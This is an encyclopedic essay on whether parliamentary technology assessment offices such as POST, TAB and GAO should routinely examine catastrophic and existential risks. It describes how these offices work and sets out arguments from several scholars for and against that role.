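# Catastrophic Risk in Routine Technology Assessment

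## What technology assessment does, and what a catastrophic risk is

Technology assessment is policy research that examines the possible social, economic, environmental and ethical effects of a technology in order to advise decision-makers. Its best-known customers are parliaments, several of which keep an office or pay an outside institute to write reports on subjects as different as gene editing, 5G networks and the twice-yearly clock change. People disagree about whether assessors should also look routinely for risks that could kill a large part of humanity or end civilisation, and about who should look if the offices cannot. The answers depend largely on what the offices' everyday work involves.

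### The offices and the kinds of assessment

Technology assessment began with politicians. *Science Advice to Parliaments* (Grunwald, 2026) gives two motives for the US Congress to pass the Technology Assessment Act in 1972: technical progress was visibly doing damage as well as good, and the president and the departments had far more money and expertise than Congress for dealing with it. The resulting Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) worked from 1974 to 1995, when Congress withdrew its funding, and produced about 750 studies. It commissioned much of the underlying research from universities and other contractors and focused on combining the results for legislators. Later offices copied this approach.

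European parliaments began setting up their own offices in the 1980s, and in 1990 these formed the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA), which by Grunwald's count has thirteen full and twelve associate members. In Washington the work passed to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, which began with a pilot in 2002 and made assessment a permanent function in 2008. GAO's *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021) defines the task broadly, as a balanced analysis of the "primary, secondary, indirect, and delayed interactions" of an innovation with society, the environment and the economy. This definition does not exclude catastrophes, but it does not require a team to look for them.

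The field has no agreed classification, but four names recur. Parliamentary technology assessment is work done for a legislature, whoever carries it out. Participatory assessment brings in citizens and interest groups as assessors, for instance through consensus conferences or scenario workshops. Constructive assessment, which Dutch researchers developed, feeds what the assessors learn back into the design of the technology. Real-time assessment runs social research alongside the laboratory work from an early stage, so each can influence the other. These categories overlap, since a parliamentary office may well use participatory methods.

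### One study from commission to report

The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) serves both houses of the UK Parliament. It has 13 permanent staff, eight of them on research, and can produce roughly 30 major briefings a year. Its standard product is the POSTnote, a short review of the evidence on one topic, and Bennett (2026), in *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology*, sets out week by week how the office makes one. (Oliver Bennett is the head of POST, which makes his article good evidence for the procedure and weaker evidence for how well it works.)

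A topic starts as a suggestion from a member, a parliamentary team, POST's staff or its board. Staff check that no other research team in parliament is doing the same work, then rank the suggestions by four criteria: how far a briefing would help members do their job, how timely it would be, what POST's method would add, and whether the parliamentary libraries have similar research out or planned. The size of the possible harm is not a criterion, though a large harm would presumably count under the first. The shortlist goes to the board, which meets about once a quarter. According to POST's *About our board*, the board includes MPs and peers in rough proportion to party strength, experts nominated by the national academies, and representatives of parliamentary teams. The board's role is advisory, and under POST's *Editorial policy* the authors and the Head of POST are responsible for the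 choice of topics and the content of briefings.

POST then announces the project and invites researchers to send in short contributions, usually over six to eight weeks. Formal production takes 13 weeks, the same length as a POST fellowship. Most projects have a fellow, an externally funded PhD student who does much of the research and drafting under a permanent member of staff.

In the first three weeks the fellow and the supervisor settle the scope. They talk to colleagues in the library and the committees, and sometimes to the member who suggested the topic. They also review the literature to gain a basic understanding, find broad themes and list people to interview, without trying to cover everything. Interviews take place in weeks two to five, with a maximum of 15; if more people need to be consulted, the fellow groups them into roundtables. The interviewees include academics, companies,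 public interest organisations, civil servants and parliamentarians, partly for impartiality and partly because members need to know how the evidence bears on policy. The Oxford Scientist's *Internship at POST* gives one fellow's account of this stage, for a note on young people's mental health. The fellow crossed London to meet experts, telephoned others, sent many emails, and had to fit the subject into four pages that a non-specialist could follow.

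The first draft is due by week eight. The current limit is 3,600 words, excluding the summary, headings, tables and charts, and about 2,100 of those go to the key issues. POST gives its authors a list of fourteen common kinds of issue, from devolved matters to economic benefits. One is safety, which includes public health, data security and "wider risks". Issues that the fellow has no room to discuss can go into a bulleted list of other issues identified. The template therefore has a small place for catastrophic risk, and the author decides whether to use it.

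Two parliamentary colleagues check the draft, mainly for impartiality and accessibility. By week 10 it goes to outside reviewers, including the board, the relevant government department or regulator, and people from the different sides of the question. They have ten working days to respond. In week 13 the Head of POST and a professional editor review it. POST then publishes the note, puts printed copies in the parliamentary libraries and sends it to whoever commissioned it. The note contains no conclusions or recommendations from POST. At most, it ends with a table of considerations that a member might weigh when judging a policy.

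POST looks further ahead in separate horizon scans. For its 2024 scan, it consulted hundreds of experts about issues that parliament might have to deal with over the next five years.

Other offices follow a similar process on a larger scale. The Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB), which Grunwald heads, invites topics from committees and parliamentary groups about every 18 months. It usually receives 40 to 50 and has the resources for around 12. According to TAB's *Working method*, the office assesses in writing whether each proposed study is scientifically feasible. Rapporteurs from the parties then choose topics by consensus, and the research committee makes the final decision. The consensus rule is meant to stop the majority from rejecting the minority's topics, though it presumably also lets any one party block a topic. TAB commissions expert reports from outside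 institutions, holds workshops on interim results and compiles a final report. In TAB's early years, these final reports could run to several hundred pages.

POST stops at considerations, but TAB usually develops alternative courses of action and discusses the consequences of each. GAO does something similar in some of its work and calls the results policy options. A team first sets a policy objective, which in the 5G assessment, for example, was to achieve the networks' expected capabilities and uses in the United States. The team then lists what legislators, agencies, standards bodies or companies could do towards that objective, and compares the options on factors such as cost, legal implications, size of impact and uncertainty, without ranking them overall. GAO also tells its teams to document whatever they leave out of scope, because those decisions limit what they can conclude. A reader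 of a GAO assessment should therefore be able to find out whether the team considered a catastrophic outcome and set it aside, provided that someone thought of it at the scoping stage.

### The Collingridge dilemma

All these offices have a problem of timing. While a technology is young, a government can still change it cheaply, but nobody knows much about its effects. By the time the effects are clear, companies have invested in it, users depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980.

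An assessor cannot escape the dilemma but can sometimes ease it by getting the missing knowledge while the technology is still easy to change. For example, after TAB's study of nanotechnology, the Bundestag called on the federal government in 2003 to promote research into the toxicity of nanomaterials, when their health risks were still only a possibility. With most technologies, an early mistake does damage that a later parliament can partly repair. After an unforeseen global catastrophe, there may be no later parliament to repair the damage or learn from it.

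### Catastrophic, existential and systemic risk

A catastrophic risk is a possibility of harm on a global scale, such as the death of a large share of humanity. Some authors and some statutes set the threshold much lower, so it is worth checking which meaning is in play. An existential risk is the gravest kind of catastrophic risk: a possibility of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A systemic risk is one that arises from interactions among many actors or systems. (The EU AI Act uses the phrase in a legal sense of its own.)

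Electricity supply shows the difference. TAB studied how a long blackout across several regions would affect Germany, and Grunwald reports that numerous deaths would be likely after just a few days. The danger is systemic because water, food, health care and communications all depend on electricity, and a small fault can spread through chains of events and feedback loops until the whole system is unstable. The disaster would still be national rather than global.

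Now suppose that a solar storm disabled the grids on every continent for a year, and a large share of humanity died of hunger and disease. That would be a catastrophe. If the survivors rebuilt over the following centuries, humanity would have kept its prospects. The catastrophe would be existential if nobody survived or if the survivors could never rebuild. The same storm could lead to either outcome, and its likelihood does not affect the distinction. "Systemic" describes how harm comes about, while "catastrophic" and "existential" describe how large and lasting it is. A catastrophe need not be systemic, since a large asteroid could cause one by impact alone, and many systemic failures kill nobody.

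### Expected loss

Risk analysis is the estimation of how likely a defined harm is and how large it would be. The usual way to combine the two numbers is to multiply them. The product is the expected loss:

expected loss = probability × size of the loss

A machine with a 1 in 10 chance of causing an accident that kills 50 people has an expected loss of 5 deaths. A chemical plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 5,000 people has the same expected loss, although the two cases look quite different to anyone living nearby.

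Suppose next that a new technology would certainly save 2,000 lives but has a 1 in a million chance of killing everyone alive, about 8 billion people. The expected loss is 8,000 deaths, four times the benefit, so by this calculation a government should refuse the technology. If the chance is 1 in a billion, the expected loss is 8 deaths and the government should accept it. The expected loss equals the benefit at 1 in 4 million. An assessor could get a usable estimate of the machine's risk by counting accidents with similar machines. There is no such record for human extinction, so the decision depends on which very small probability the assessor chooses, and no one has observed any of them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, among others, objects to treating such guesses as known probabilities. The calculation also counts only people now alive, and the expected loss would be far larger if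 it included the future generations that extinction would prevent.

This kind of arithmetic is a small part of what assessment offices do. GAO gives its teams twelve examples of analytical methods and approaches, and only one, decision analysis, consists of weighing the probabilities of outcomes against their magnitudes. The examples also include scenarios, checklists and roadmaps, which teams can use to identify a possible effect without quantifying it.

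### Two fields that grew apart

Technology assessment offices have served legislatures since the 1970s, and the legislatures have shaped how they work. An office must respond to a committee's question within a budget and a deadline, with an answer acceptable to every party. Grunwald considers it an advantage of the German arrangement that TAB does not spend time on topics of little or no interest to the Bundestag.

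The study of catastrophic and existential risk developed outside technology assessment, mostly after 2000, among philosophers and risk researchers in universities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "existential risk" its present meaning in 2002. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005 (it closed in 2024), and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed in 2012. These researchers did not work for parliaments, and they could choose their subjects by how bad the worst outcome would be.

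The two fields still often studied the same technologies. TAB's more than 200 reports for the Bundestag include studies of synthetic biology, climate engineering, nanotechnology and autonomous weapons, all of which also appear in the literature on catastrophe. The fields differed mainly in the questions they asked. An assessment office asks how a technology is likely to affect a society and what a legislature might do about it, whereas a catastrophe researcher starts from the worst outcome and works back to the technologies that could cause it.

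Authors take three positions on whether routine assessment, the ordinary studies an office produces on commission, should also take up the second question. Some want every assessment to examine catastrophic risk, because decision-makers encounter a new technology in these studies while they can still change it. Others would leave such risks to specialised bodies, arguing that an office with a fixed client, a small budget and a few months per study cannot analyse them properly. A third group opposes letting catastrophic risks set the priorities of assessment at all, since speculation about the worst case can draw attention away from harms that are already happening or much better understood.

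## The case for examining catastrophic risk in every assessment

Trond Arne Undheim, a futures researcher who ran a study of global risks at Stanford, makes the most direct call for assessors to take up catastrophic risk. In *In search of better methods for the longitudinal assessment of tech-derived X-risks*, Undheim (2024) argues that technology assessment should align itself with the study of existential risks ("X-risks"). Most other support for this position comes from authors who wrote for different readers, such as journal editors and research funders. Their arguments need an extra premise or two before they apply to an assessment office, and these extra premises are often the weak ones.

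### Undheim's scenarios and survey

Undheim's proposal is mainly about method. Scenario planners write several detailed accounts of how the future might go, so that an organisation can ask how it would cope with each. He compared five long-running programmes that do this on a global scale: the oil company Shell's scenarios, the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the Seven Revolutions scenarios of CSIS (a Washington think tank), the Millennium Project's State of the Future, and Global Trends 2040 from the US National Intelligence Council. He interviewed people who worked on them and read their publications.

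In his view, all five programmes base their narratives on strong data, keep to plausible scenarios and plan how to engage people with the results. But he found that they lack a common vocabulary and a theory of how one failure sets off the next. He wanted them to be more rigorous and more open about their methods, and to draw on more disciplines.

Undheim's plausible scenarios exclude "wild cards", the futurists' term for improbable events with huge effects, yet a global catastrophe looks like one. He presumably resolves this tension in his advice through cascades, which are chains of risks that amplify each other. Each step can be plausible even if the final result is extreme.

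*Scenarios 2075* (Undheim, 2023) reports that a sample of 145 experts did not consider 2075 a relevant time frame for human extinction, though they were already strongly concerned about 2225 and beyond. They worried most about technology, particularly biotechnology, AI and the combination of the two. The survey used the term "expert" loosely. Its call for participants, on the page of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Stanford Cascading Risk Study*, invited activists, students and executives as well as scientists, and offered five short videos of global disaster "to inspire discussion". People who answer such a call are probably more worried than average, which makes their lack of concern about 2075 more telling. An office like POST, whose horizon scan covers five years, would find it hard to turn concern about 2225 into a briefing.

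*Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, a modelling study from the same Stanford initiative, converted the five disaster stories into 19 indicators of growth or decline and projected them to 2075. The modelled world recovered within 25 years after any single catastrophe, but several in quick succession produced a long depression with no visible recovery in that time. When the researchers also assumed a modest interaction between the shocks, three to five at once led to what they call a path towards extinction, meaning a steep downward spiral like the fall of past civilisations. This is weak evidence, because the researchers chose the size of the shocks and the strength of the interaction, and the model tracks economic decline but not deaths. If the general pattern is right, though, an assessor who studies one technology at a time could correctly find each survivable and still miss the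 danger of several catastrophes close together.

### How unlikely a disaster must be before an office can ignore it

The philosopher Huw Price makes the broadest argument. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he thinks public debate lacks a slogan for a basic rule of safety: "Always keep an eye on ways that things could go badly wrong". Applied to an assessment office, his argument would run as follows.

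1. The worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.
2. Some of the technologies that offices assess might cause a global catastrophe.
3. An office cannot tell whether that outcome is unlikely enough to ignore unless it looks.
4. So an office should look for catastrophic risk in every assessment.

Only the first premise is Price's. He defends it by comparing how bad different mistakes are, drawing on the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many people as possible heart attack victims even though they turn out to be fine, because sending home one real case is much worse. A criminal court lets some guilty people go because it regards convicting an innocent person as the worse error. Price concludes that, for a possible catastrophe, anyone who wants to dismiss the warning carries a heavier burden of proof than the people who raise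 it. He mainly criticizes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argues that the editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss the doomsday, though he does not claim that it is likely.

To show how low the risk threshold should be, Price uses the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, found that NASA's engineers put the risk nearer 1 in 100. Price thinks AI needs a much stricter standard than either, and suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit. Even at that level, the expected loss from a technology that could kill all 8 billion people would be 800 deaths. The comparison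 is loose because aviation's figure is a rate across millions of flights, while human extinction could happen only once.

The best-known objection is Pascal's mugging. If a large enough disaster makes even a tiny probability matter, anyone can block any project by claiming it might destroy the world. Price accepts that the objection is reasonable. He answers that we can rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, and adds that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny.

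That answer works for an assessment office only if its staff can tell a serious warning from a frivolous one. Offices are fairly good at this, since much of their work is finding and interviewing the right experts. Judging a warning is harder when the experts disagree, as Price says they do about AI, with major figures on both sides. POST's reviewers check every draft for impartiality, and an office that has to satisfy all parties would naturally present the two sides as equals. Under Price's principle, however, the side that wants to set the risk aside has more to prove. An office could openly adopt the principle as a rule about evidence, but it would first have to persuade its board and its members.

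The argument also supports less than its conclusion suggests. Considering a risk takes much less work than analysing it. A minute's thought is enough to rule out a catastrophe from the twice-yearly clock change, so nobody needs to study that possibility in detail. Price's principle therefore justifies a brief check in every assessment, perhaps through a few screening questions, but detailed analysis in very few.

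Price gives two further reasons for keeping the work in general institutions. First, he argues that when a risk is new and no institution is responsible for it, the duty falls on whichever institutions can influence the debate. He names national academies and scientific journals, and a parliament's own research office seems at least as good a candidate. This duty would presumably shrink once a specialised body existed. Second, he thinks that a technology's short-term and long-term risks are connected, because decisions made now constrain later ones, and that splitting them between separate groups of specialists is inefficient.

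### Catching a technology while it can still change

The Collingridge dilemma suggests a second argument, this time about timing:

1. A government can change a technology cheaply only while the technology is young.
2. After a global catastrophe there may be nobody left to correct the mistake.
3. Assessment offices examine technologies while they are young.
4. So they should look for catastrophic risks at that stage.

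Acting early sometimes works. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives the example of blinding laser weapons, which states agreed to ban in 1995, before any army had used them on the battlefield. His example of acting late is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code. The US began fitting these in the 1960s, when the weapons were already in service. The armed forces resented them, installation lagged for years, and the codes may have been set to all zeros.

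Scale matters as well as age. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of how quickly to expand a risky technology, can include a rate λ(l, t) at which people make a harmful technology safe at time t when it operates at scale l. The model assumes that this rate falls or stays the same as l grows, which seems reasonable for a product with millions of users. The paper mostly studies a different benefit of going slowly, which is learning whether the technology is harmful.

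The premise that offices see technologies early is more doubtful. By the time a topic interests parliament, a company may well be selling the product. TAB's nanotechnology study came early enough, but an early study can still miss the danger. *Do not only apply precaution afterwards*, from the Dutch technology assessment institute Rathenau Instituut, observes that uncertain risks have often come to light late because they did not fit the accepted models of risk. The ban on three neonicotinoid insecticides came only after scientists and campaigners had shown flaws in the earlier risk assessments.

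Foresight also fails for ordinary reasons. In the Soviet Union in the 1960s, Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how to make surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no value in the work and let him publish it, and American engineers used it to build the stealth bomber. Sandberg still thinks prediction can work, and expects it to work better when the danger lies in a defining feature of the technology, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. Before anyone built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than a conventional bomb, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Similarly, an assessor does not need a long record of accidents to see a danger in experiments that make a pathogen spread more easily. So an office has a decent chance of spotting a catastrophic risk early if the risk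 is obvious from what the technology does, and a much poorer chance if the risk depends on how people later combine or misuse it.

### The German tradition of prospective assessment

Wolfgang Liebert and Jan C. Schmidt tried to address the problem of lateness. Their prospective technology assessment starts during research, when scientists are still choosing their aims, and examines the science as well as the products that may come of it. Their working criterion is a rule from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that when the stakes are high enough, a bad prognosis should take priority over a good one.

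Jonas had several reasons for the rule. He argued that evolution proceeds by small steps and can tolerate many mistakes, whereas modern technology takes large steps that leave little time for correction. Technical developments also gather momentum, so people are freer at the first step than at any later one. And he held that nobody has the right to gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole, even for a great benefit.

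This position is stricter than Price's. Price allows that a disaster can be improbable enough to ignore, but Jonas hardly allows this when humanity's survival is at stake. Pascal's mugging is therefore a more serious objection to Jonas, and anyone who applies his rule needs some test of which bad prognoses count. A parliamentary office would also find the rule hard to apply. Its staff would need enough access to laboratories to judge research in progress, and a client willing to pay for a study of something that might never become a product. The legislature would also have to accept advice that gives one kind of forecast priority from the start. Prospective assessment may suit a research funder better than a parliament, because a funder decides early which projects go ahead.

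### Reaching people who do not share the concern

Even a correct warning achieves little if the people in charge do not care about it. In *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, Seth Baum (2015) argues that a lot can be done about catastrophes without persuading people to care about the far future. The common case for preventing catastrophes is that they could damage civilisation for thousands or millions of years, but Baum points out that many people have no interest in helping the far future and care mainly about the near future, or about themselves and their communities.

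Two features make an action easier to sell. It may have co-benefits, meaning that it also brings people something they already want, or it may be "mainstreamed", meaning that it fits into an activity they already carry out. Baum recommends starting with actions that have both. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the think tank where he works, applies this to itself: GCRI aims for solutions that work from the decision-makers' perspective, because they often do not share its beliefs and values. For assessment, the reasoning would be:

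1. Many people who make decisions about technology have little interest in the far future or in extinction.
2. They will still help to reduce catastrophic risk if doing so fits what they already want or already do.
3. Legislators already commission and read technology assessments.
4. So an assessment is a good place to tell them about catastrophic risk.

TAB's blackout study shows how this could work. A member of the Bundestag can want water and hospitals to survive a two-week power cut without caring about civilisational collapse, and some of the same preparations would help in a much longer and wider failure. The Sendai Framework, the UN agreement that already guides governments' work on reducing disasters, could play a similar role. *Existential risk and rapid technological change*, a study by the UN's disaster risk office, UNDRR, places existential risk within the framework's scope. Ordinary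 cost-benefit analysis might also justify some prevention, because a catastrophe would kill present voters.

Technology assessment offices reach legislators partly by giving them what they ask for. An office can add some unrequested material to a report on a requested subject, but if it does so often, legislators may start to skip those pages or complain about them. Either reaction would weaken the access to legislators that made the office attractive.

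Baum says that co-benefits have limits, because some measures demand so much sacrifice that only people who already care about the far future will take them. A temporary halt to a profitable technology might be one. In *The Emergence of a Cascading X-Risks Paradigm Steeped in Transdisciplinarity*, Undheim (2023) also worries that ordinary political discourse may lack the tools to deal with cascading risks. Baum's argument is therefore good support for including useful precautions that require little sacrifice in ordinary assessments, but much weaker support for using those assessments to propose measures that require a lot.

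### How one technology can offset another's risk

Assessment offices usually study one technology at a time. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, make a similar observation about the wider field of responsible innovation, where most efforts have gone into shaping individual technologies. They propose looking at several technologies together and influencing which arrives first. The idea comes from Nick Bostrom, and they distinguish three kinds of technology that can reduce the risk from another:

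- A safety technology modifies the risky one, as carbon capture does for a coal-fired power station.
- A defensive technology leaves the risky one as it is but reduces the harm, as a vaccine does against an engineered virus.
- A substitute provides similar benefits with less risk, as solar power does for fossil fuels.

Sandberg, one of the co-authors, uses encryption to show why the order in which technologies arrive matters. A fully developed quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption now in use, but researchers can already design encryption that should withstand it. If banks, hospitals and governments install the new encryption first, quantum computers will be able to do useful work while exposing few secrets. If the computers come first, everyone who depends on the old encryption will be vulnerable until they replace it.

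An office that studied quantum computing alone would list code-breaking among the harms. If it studied the new encryption alone, it would find an expensive defence against a machine that does not exist yet. It would have to consider both to see that paying for the encryption early is a cheap way to make the computer safer. Broken encryption is not a global catastrophe by itself, but the same reasoning applies to technologies that might cause one:

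1. How dangerous a technology is depends partly on which other technologies exist when it arrives.
2. Governments can sometimes change the order of arrival.
3. A study of a single technology will usually overlook this.
4. So assessments should examine how technologies raise or lower each other's risks, including catastrophic ones.

Sandberg would rather change the order by speeding up the protective technology than by slowing down the dangerous one. He reviewed past bans and concluded that they can work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority makes the decision, but that none was completely effective. Slowing down a dangerous technology is harder when more actors could use it. Suppose that 20 well-meaning laboratories could each release a dangerous organism, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging the release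 to be safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Having more actors helps with a protective technology, because work on a vaccine can begin if just one funder sees its value.

Solar power is his main evidence that governments and companies can deliberately speed up a protective technology. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 per cent with every doubling of the total volume shipped. At that rate, ten doublings would cut the price to roughly a tenth of the original (0.8¹⁰), so early support that increases sales also makes the technology cheaper for later buyers.

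*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) revisits the 1955 essay "Can We Survive Technology?", in which the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could advance good technologies without bad ones. He argued that the parts of science and technology are too intertwined to suppress one of them, and that attempts to keep military research apart from open research succeed for perhaps half a decade. That limit is a serious problem for anyone who wants to prevent a technology permanently, but it matters less for changing the order in which technologies arrive, since five years might be enough to install new encryption or finish a vaccine.

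A protective technology can also bring risks of its own. *The low‐carbon risk society* identifies 12 risk trade-offs for each of three low-carbon innovations: solar energy, electric vehicles and energy-efficiency retrofits. An office that recommends a substitute would have to assess the substitute too. Prediction is hardest for general-purpose technologies such as AI, whose effects are indirect and mixed. The later versions of the proposal are accordingly modest. In a revised preprint, Sandbrink and colleagues describe the approach as one way to generate policy options, which then need broader consideration. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), drops the original name.

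This argument supports the claim that every assessment should cover catastrophic risk less than the others do. It shows that someone should compare technologies, but one team covering a whole field might do that better than 30 authors writing separate briefings. An ordinary study can still manage the simple cases. For example, a team writing about quantum computing can interview a cryptographer and include early replacement of encryption among its policy options. Engineered pathogens are harder, because the team would have to compare vaccines, the screening of DNA orders and several methods of containment. Each of these could fill a report, so a 3,600-word POSTnote has little room to compare them.

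## The case that routine assessment cannot handle catastrophic risk

If a POSTnote is too short, parliament can pay for longer reports, but more serious critics think an assessment office would fail even with more pages. Some of their arguments, if correct, show that nobody can assess a catastrophe that has never happened, while others show only that an office serving one parliament is badly placed to do it. The difference matters to anyone who wants a specialised body, meaning an institution whose main task is catastrophic risk, because a new institution would fail too if nobody can do the work. One way to tell the arguments apart is to ask whether the difficulty would go away if twenty full-time specialists had five years to answer the same question.

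### Risk analysis needs a well-defined danger

Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, argues that risk analysis has little to contribute to debates about nanotechnology. Its methods suit well-defined dangers from familiar technologies, such as the chance that a bomb goes off by accident or that a chemical causes cancer. Analysts can handle long chains of events, including nuclear accidents, as long as they know roughly what the links are. But some critics of nanotechnology feared self-replicating machines that might eventually replace humanity, and nobody knew whether anyone could build one or what it would look like.

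Decision theorists speak of risk when they know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and of uncertainty when they do not know the probabilities. Hansson adds "great uncertainty", where people may not know what their options are, what each option could lead to, which experts to trust or how much to value the results. He thinks most technologies that do not exist yet fall into this category. An analyst studying an existing reactor can list the pumps and valves and estimate how often each one fails, but has no such parts to list for a self-replicating machine that does not exist yet.

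People in this position tend to argue from what could happen. Hansson calls this a mere possibility argument, one that draws a conclusion from the bare possibility that an action will have a certain effect. Such an argument can be good. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a new pistol and puts it to his head for fun, "it might be loaded" is reason enough to stop him, even though nobody has grounds for thinking it is. But anyone can invent an unlimited number of these arguments. Almost any action could set off conflicts that end in a war, and so could doing nothing. An office that investigated every such possibility would never finish, and one that investigated only those it happened to hear about would let its lobbyists choose its topics.

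This is a good argument against attaching a probability to every imagined disaster, but a much weaker one against looking for disasters. Some catastrophes are fairly well defined. Nuclear weapons exist, and so do laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, and analysts can study how either might go wrong. The line between risk and uncertainty is not sharp either. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), Hansson points out that treating experts' probabilities as known is already a simplification, because experts make mistakes. (The possibility that the reasoning behind an estimate is itself wrong, or argument error, affects ordinary risks too.)

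Assessment offices also rely less on probabilities than risk analysts do. Hansson thinks that under great uncertainty, the structure and validity of arguments matter more than specialised technical knowledge. A POST fellow's work is already close to comparing arguments from different sides, though few fellows have any training in logic.

He later extended his criticism to technology assessment, which he thought had also failed to predict the effects of technological choices. He proposed that both fields give up prediction and instead study alternative futures, using a five-step procedure to sort mere possibility arguments. Horner, in *Nanoethics*, similarly considers it largely futile to try to predict the consequences of computing accurately, and reports that others were quite sceptical of this claim. Whoever is right, even twenty specialists with five years could not supply the missing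 probabilities. The argument about method is therefore a reason to change what an assessment claims, but has little bearing on who should write it.

### Forecasts that nobody can check in advance

Armin Grunwald, the head of TAB, came to a similar view in the 1990s through the theory of knowledge. In *The epistemological status and cognitive limits of technology assessment*, he separates the consequences determined by a machine's design from those that depend on circumstances. Engineers can predict from the plans that a petrol engine will emit carbon dioxide, and confirm it in a laboratory, but they cannot predict how many people will buy cars or where those people will then choose to live. Grunwald thinks the effects that depend on circumstances usually matter more to an assessment, and he is sceptical that they can be predicted.

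Suppose an office forecasts that a new technology will stay in a few large laboratories, and a minister asks how reliable the forecast is. Any answer is itself a forecast, so the minister can ask how reliable the answer is, and so on. Taken strictly, this regress would also rule out weather forecasting. People sensibly rely on weather forecasters anyway, because the forecasters have made thousands of predictions and can count how many came true. An office that warns of a global catastrophe has no such record, so the regress is a practical problem there as well as a logical one.

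Grunwald also denies that anyone can prove laws about how societies respond to a technology. To show that one situation always leads to another, a researcher has to recreate the first situation and see the same result. But people learn, so a country that has been through one long blackout will not face the next one with the same habits and expectations.

He still sees a use for assessment, but thinks an office should stop trying to anticipate the future and concentrate on giving reasons that everyone can examine. A fortune-teller may sometimes be more accurate than a scientist, but her audience can only believe her or not, whereas a parliament can check each of the scientist's reasons. For a catastrophe, this would presumably mean describing how it could happen, with the evidence for each step and no overall probability. Some steps are easier to establish than others. Scientists can test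 in a laboratory whether a virus spreads more easily than it used to, but whether it escapes would depend on circumstances.

In 2026 the technology assessment journal TATuP invited papers on what nobody can know about the future, with Hansson as one of the guest editors. *Embracing the unknowable* begins by arguing that nobody can know today what people will learn tomorrow, since they would then know it already. The failed predictions it lists include Malthus on population, Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, the Club of Rome on the limits to growth and the repeated warnings of "peak oil". All four were gloomy, but their failure is little reason to discount the next warning. New knowledge can also create dangers, as the discovery of nuclear fission did, so long-range reassurance is about as unreliable as long-range alarm.

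Because forecasting is so hard, an office might try to detect problems early instead. The West German government announced plans for an "early warning network" in 1984, and Gotthard Bechmann and Fritz Gloede examined the idea in a 1991 essay, published in English in *Back to the Roots* (Grunwald, Krings and colleagues, 2025). One approach is to watch for symptoms, but this works only after the damage has become visible, and only if somebody knows what is normal. Marine algae sometimes bloom without pollution, for example, so a bloom alone is weak evidence of pollution.

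The alternative is to estimate the damage beforehand, using experiments or models. A realistic experiment may expose a natural system to the danger it is meant to prevent, while a safe laboratory experiment leaves out much of what happens in nature. Computer models omit whatever their makers don't know. Bechmann and Gloede remarked that weather forecasts for a week or more ahead were not much better than chance. Forecasters have improved a good deal since then, partly because they can compare each day's forecast with the weather that follows, but people who study human extinction get no such feedback.

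The first clear symptom of some catastrophes might be the catastrophe itself. Others resemble smaller incidents, such as laboratory accidents and false alarms in nuclear command systems, which specialists could collect and compare over many years. Guston and Sarewitz (2002) propose something similar in *Real-time technology assessment*, where early warning is part of the social research that would accompany a scientific programme from the start. Specialists would face the same limits on knowledge as everyone else, but they could at least keep the records, which an office that finishes each project in 13 weeks is not set up to do.

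### Knowing about a catastrophe without believing in it

Better evidence might not lead governments to act. Dupuy and Grinbaum (2005) argue in *Living with Uncertainty* that people can know a catastrophe is coming and not believe it. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty should not delay measures against serious damage. Dupuy and Grinbaum criticise the principle for assuming that uncertainty is what stops governments from acting. In their view, governments have usually waited for the disaster to happen and only then treated it as something they could have foreseen.

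Dupuy and Grinbaum's explanation is that people base decisions on information and past experience, and have neither for an unprecedented event. They illustrate this with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds ten red balls and ten black ones. A second holds twenty red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A player picks an urn, names a colour, and wins if a ball drawn at random has that colour. The second urn is at least as good a choice, because the player can bet on whichever colour seems more likely. Yet Ellsberg's survey of a group of leading economists supported his view that people prefer the urn whose contents they know. Dupuy and Grinbaum infer that people dislike acting without knowledge, and will do nothing if they have that option.

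Ellsberg's urn experiment is weak evidence about how people respond to warnings of catastrophe, because the economists in it were choosing between bets and none of them was ignoring a warning. Dupuy and Grinbaum also accept that people sometimes see a catastrophe coming and adjust. Their view has better support from the researcher David Fleming, who found in numerous examples that communities tend to recognise a risk to the extent that they think it has a solution. If he is right, an office should present a warning together with measures that would reduce the danger. TAB and GAO, which set out options, are better placed to do this than POST.

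Dupuy and Grinbaum's remedy, "ongoing normative assessment", depends on an unusual idea they call "projected time", which treats the future as fixed and partly produced by people's expectations of it. People ordinarily picture the future as having many possible branches, and scenario planners describe several of them. But a public forecast changes what people do. If a radio station predicts a traffic jam, drivers may avoid the road and the jam may never form. A forecaster who wants to be right therefore has to find a prediction that will still come true after everyone has heard it.

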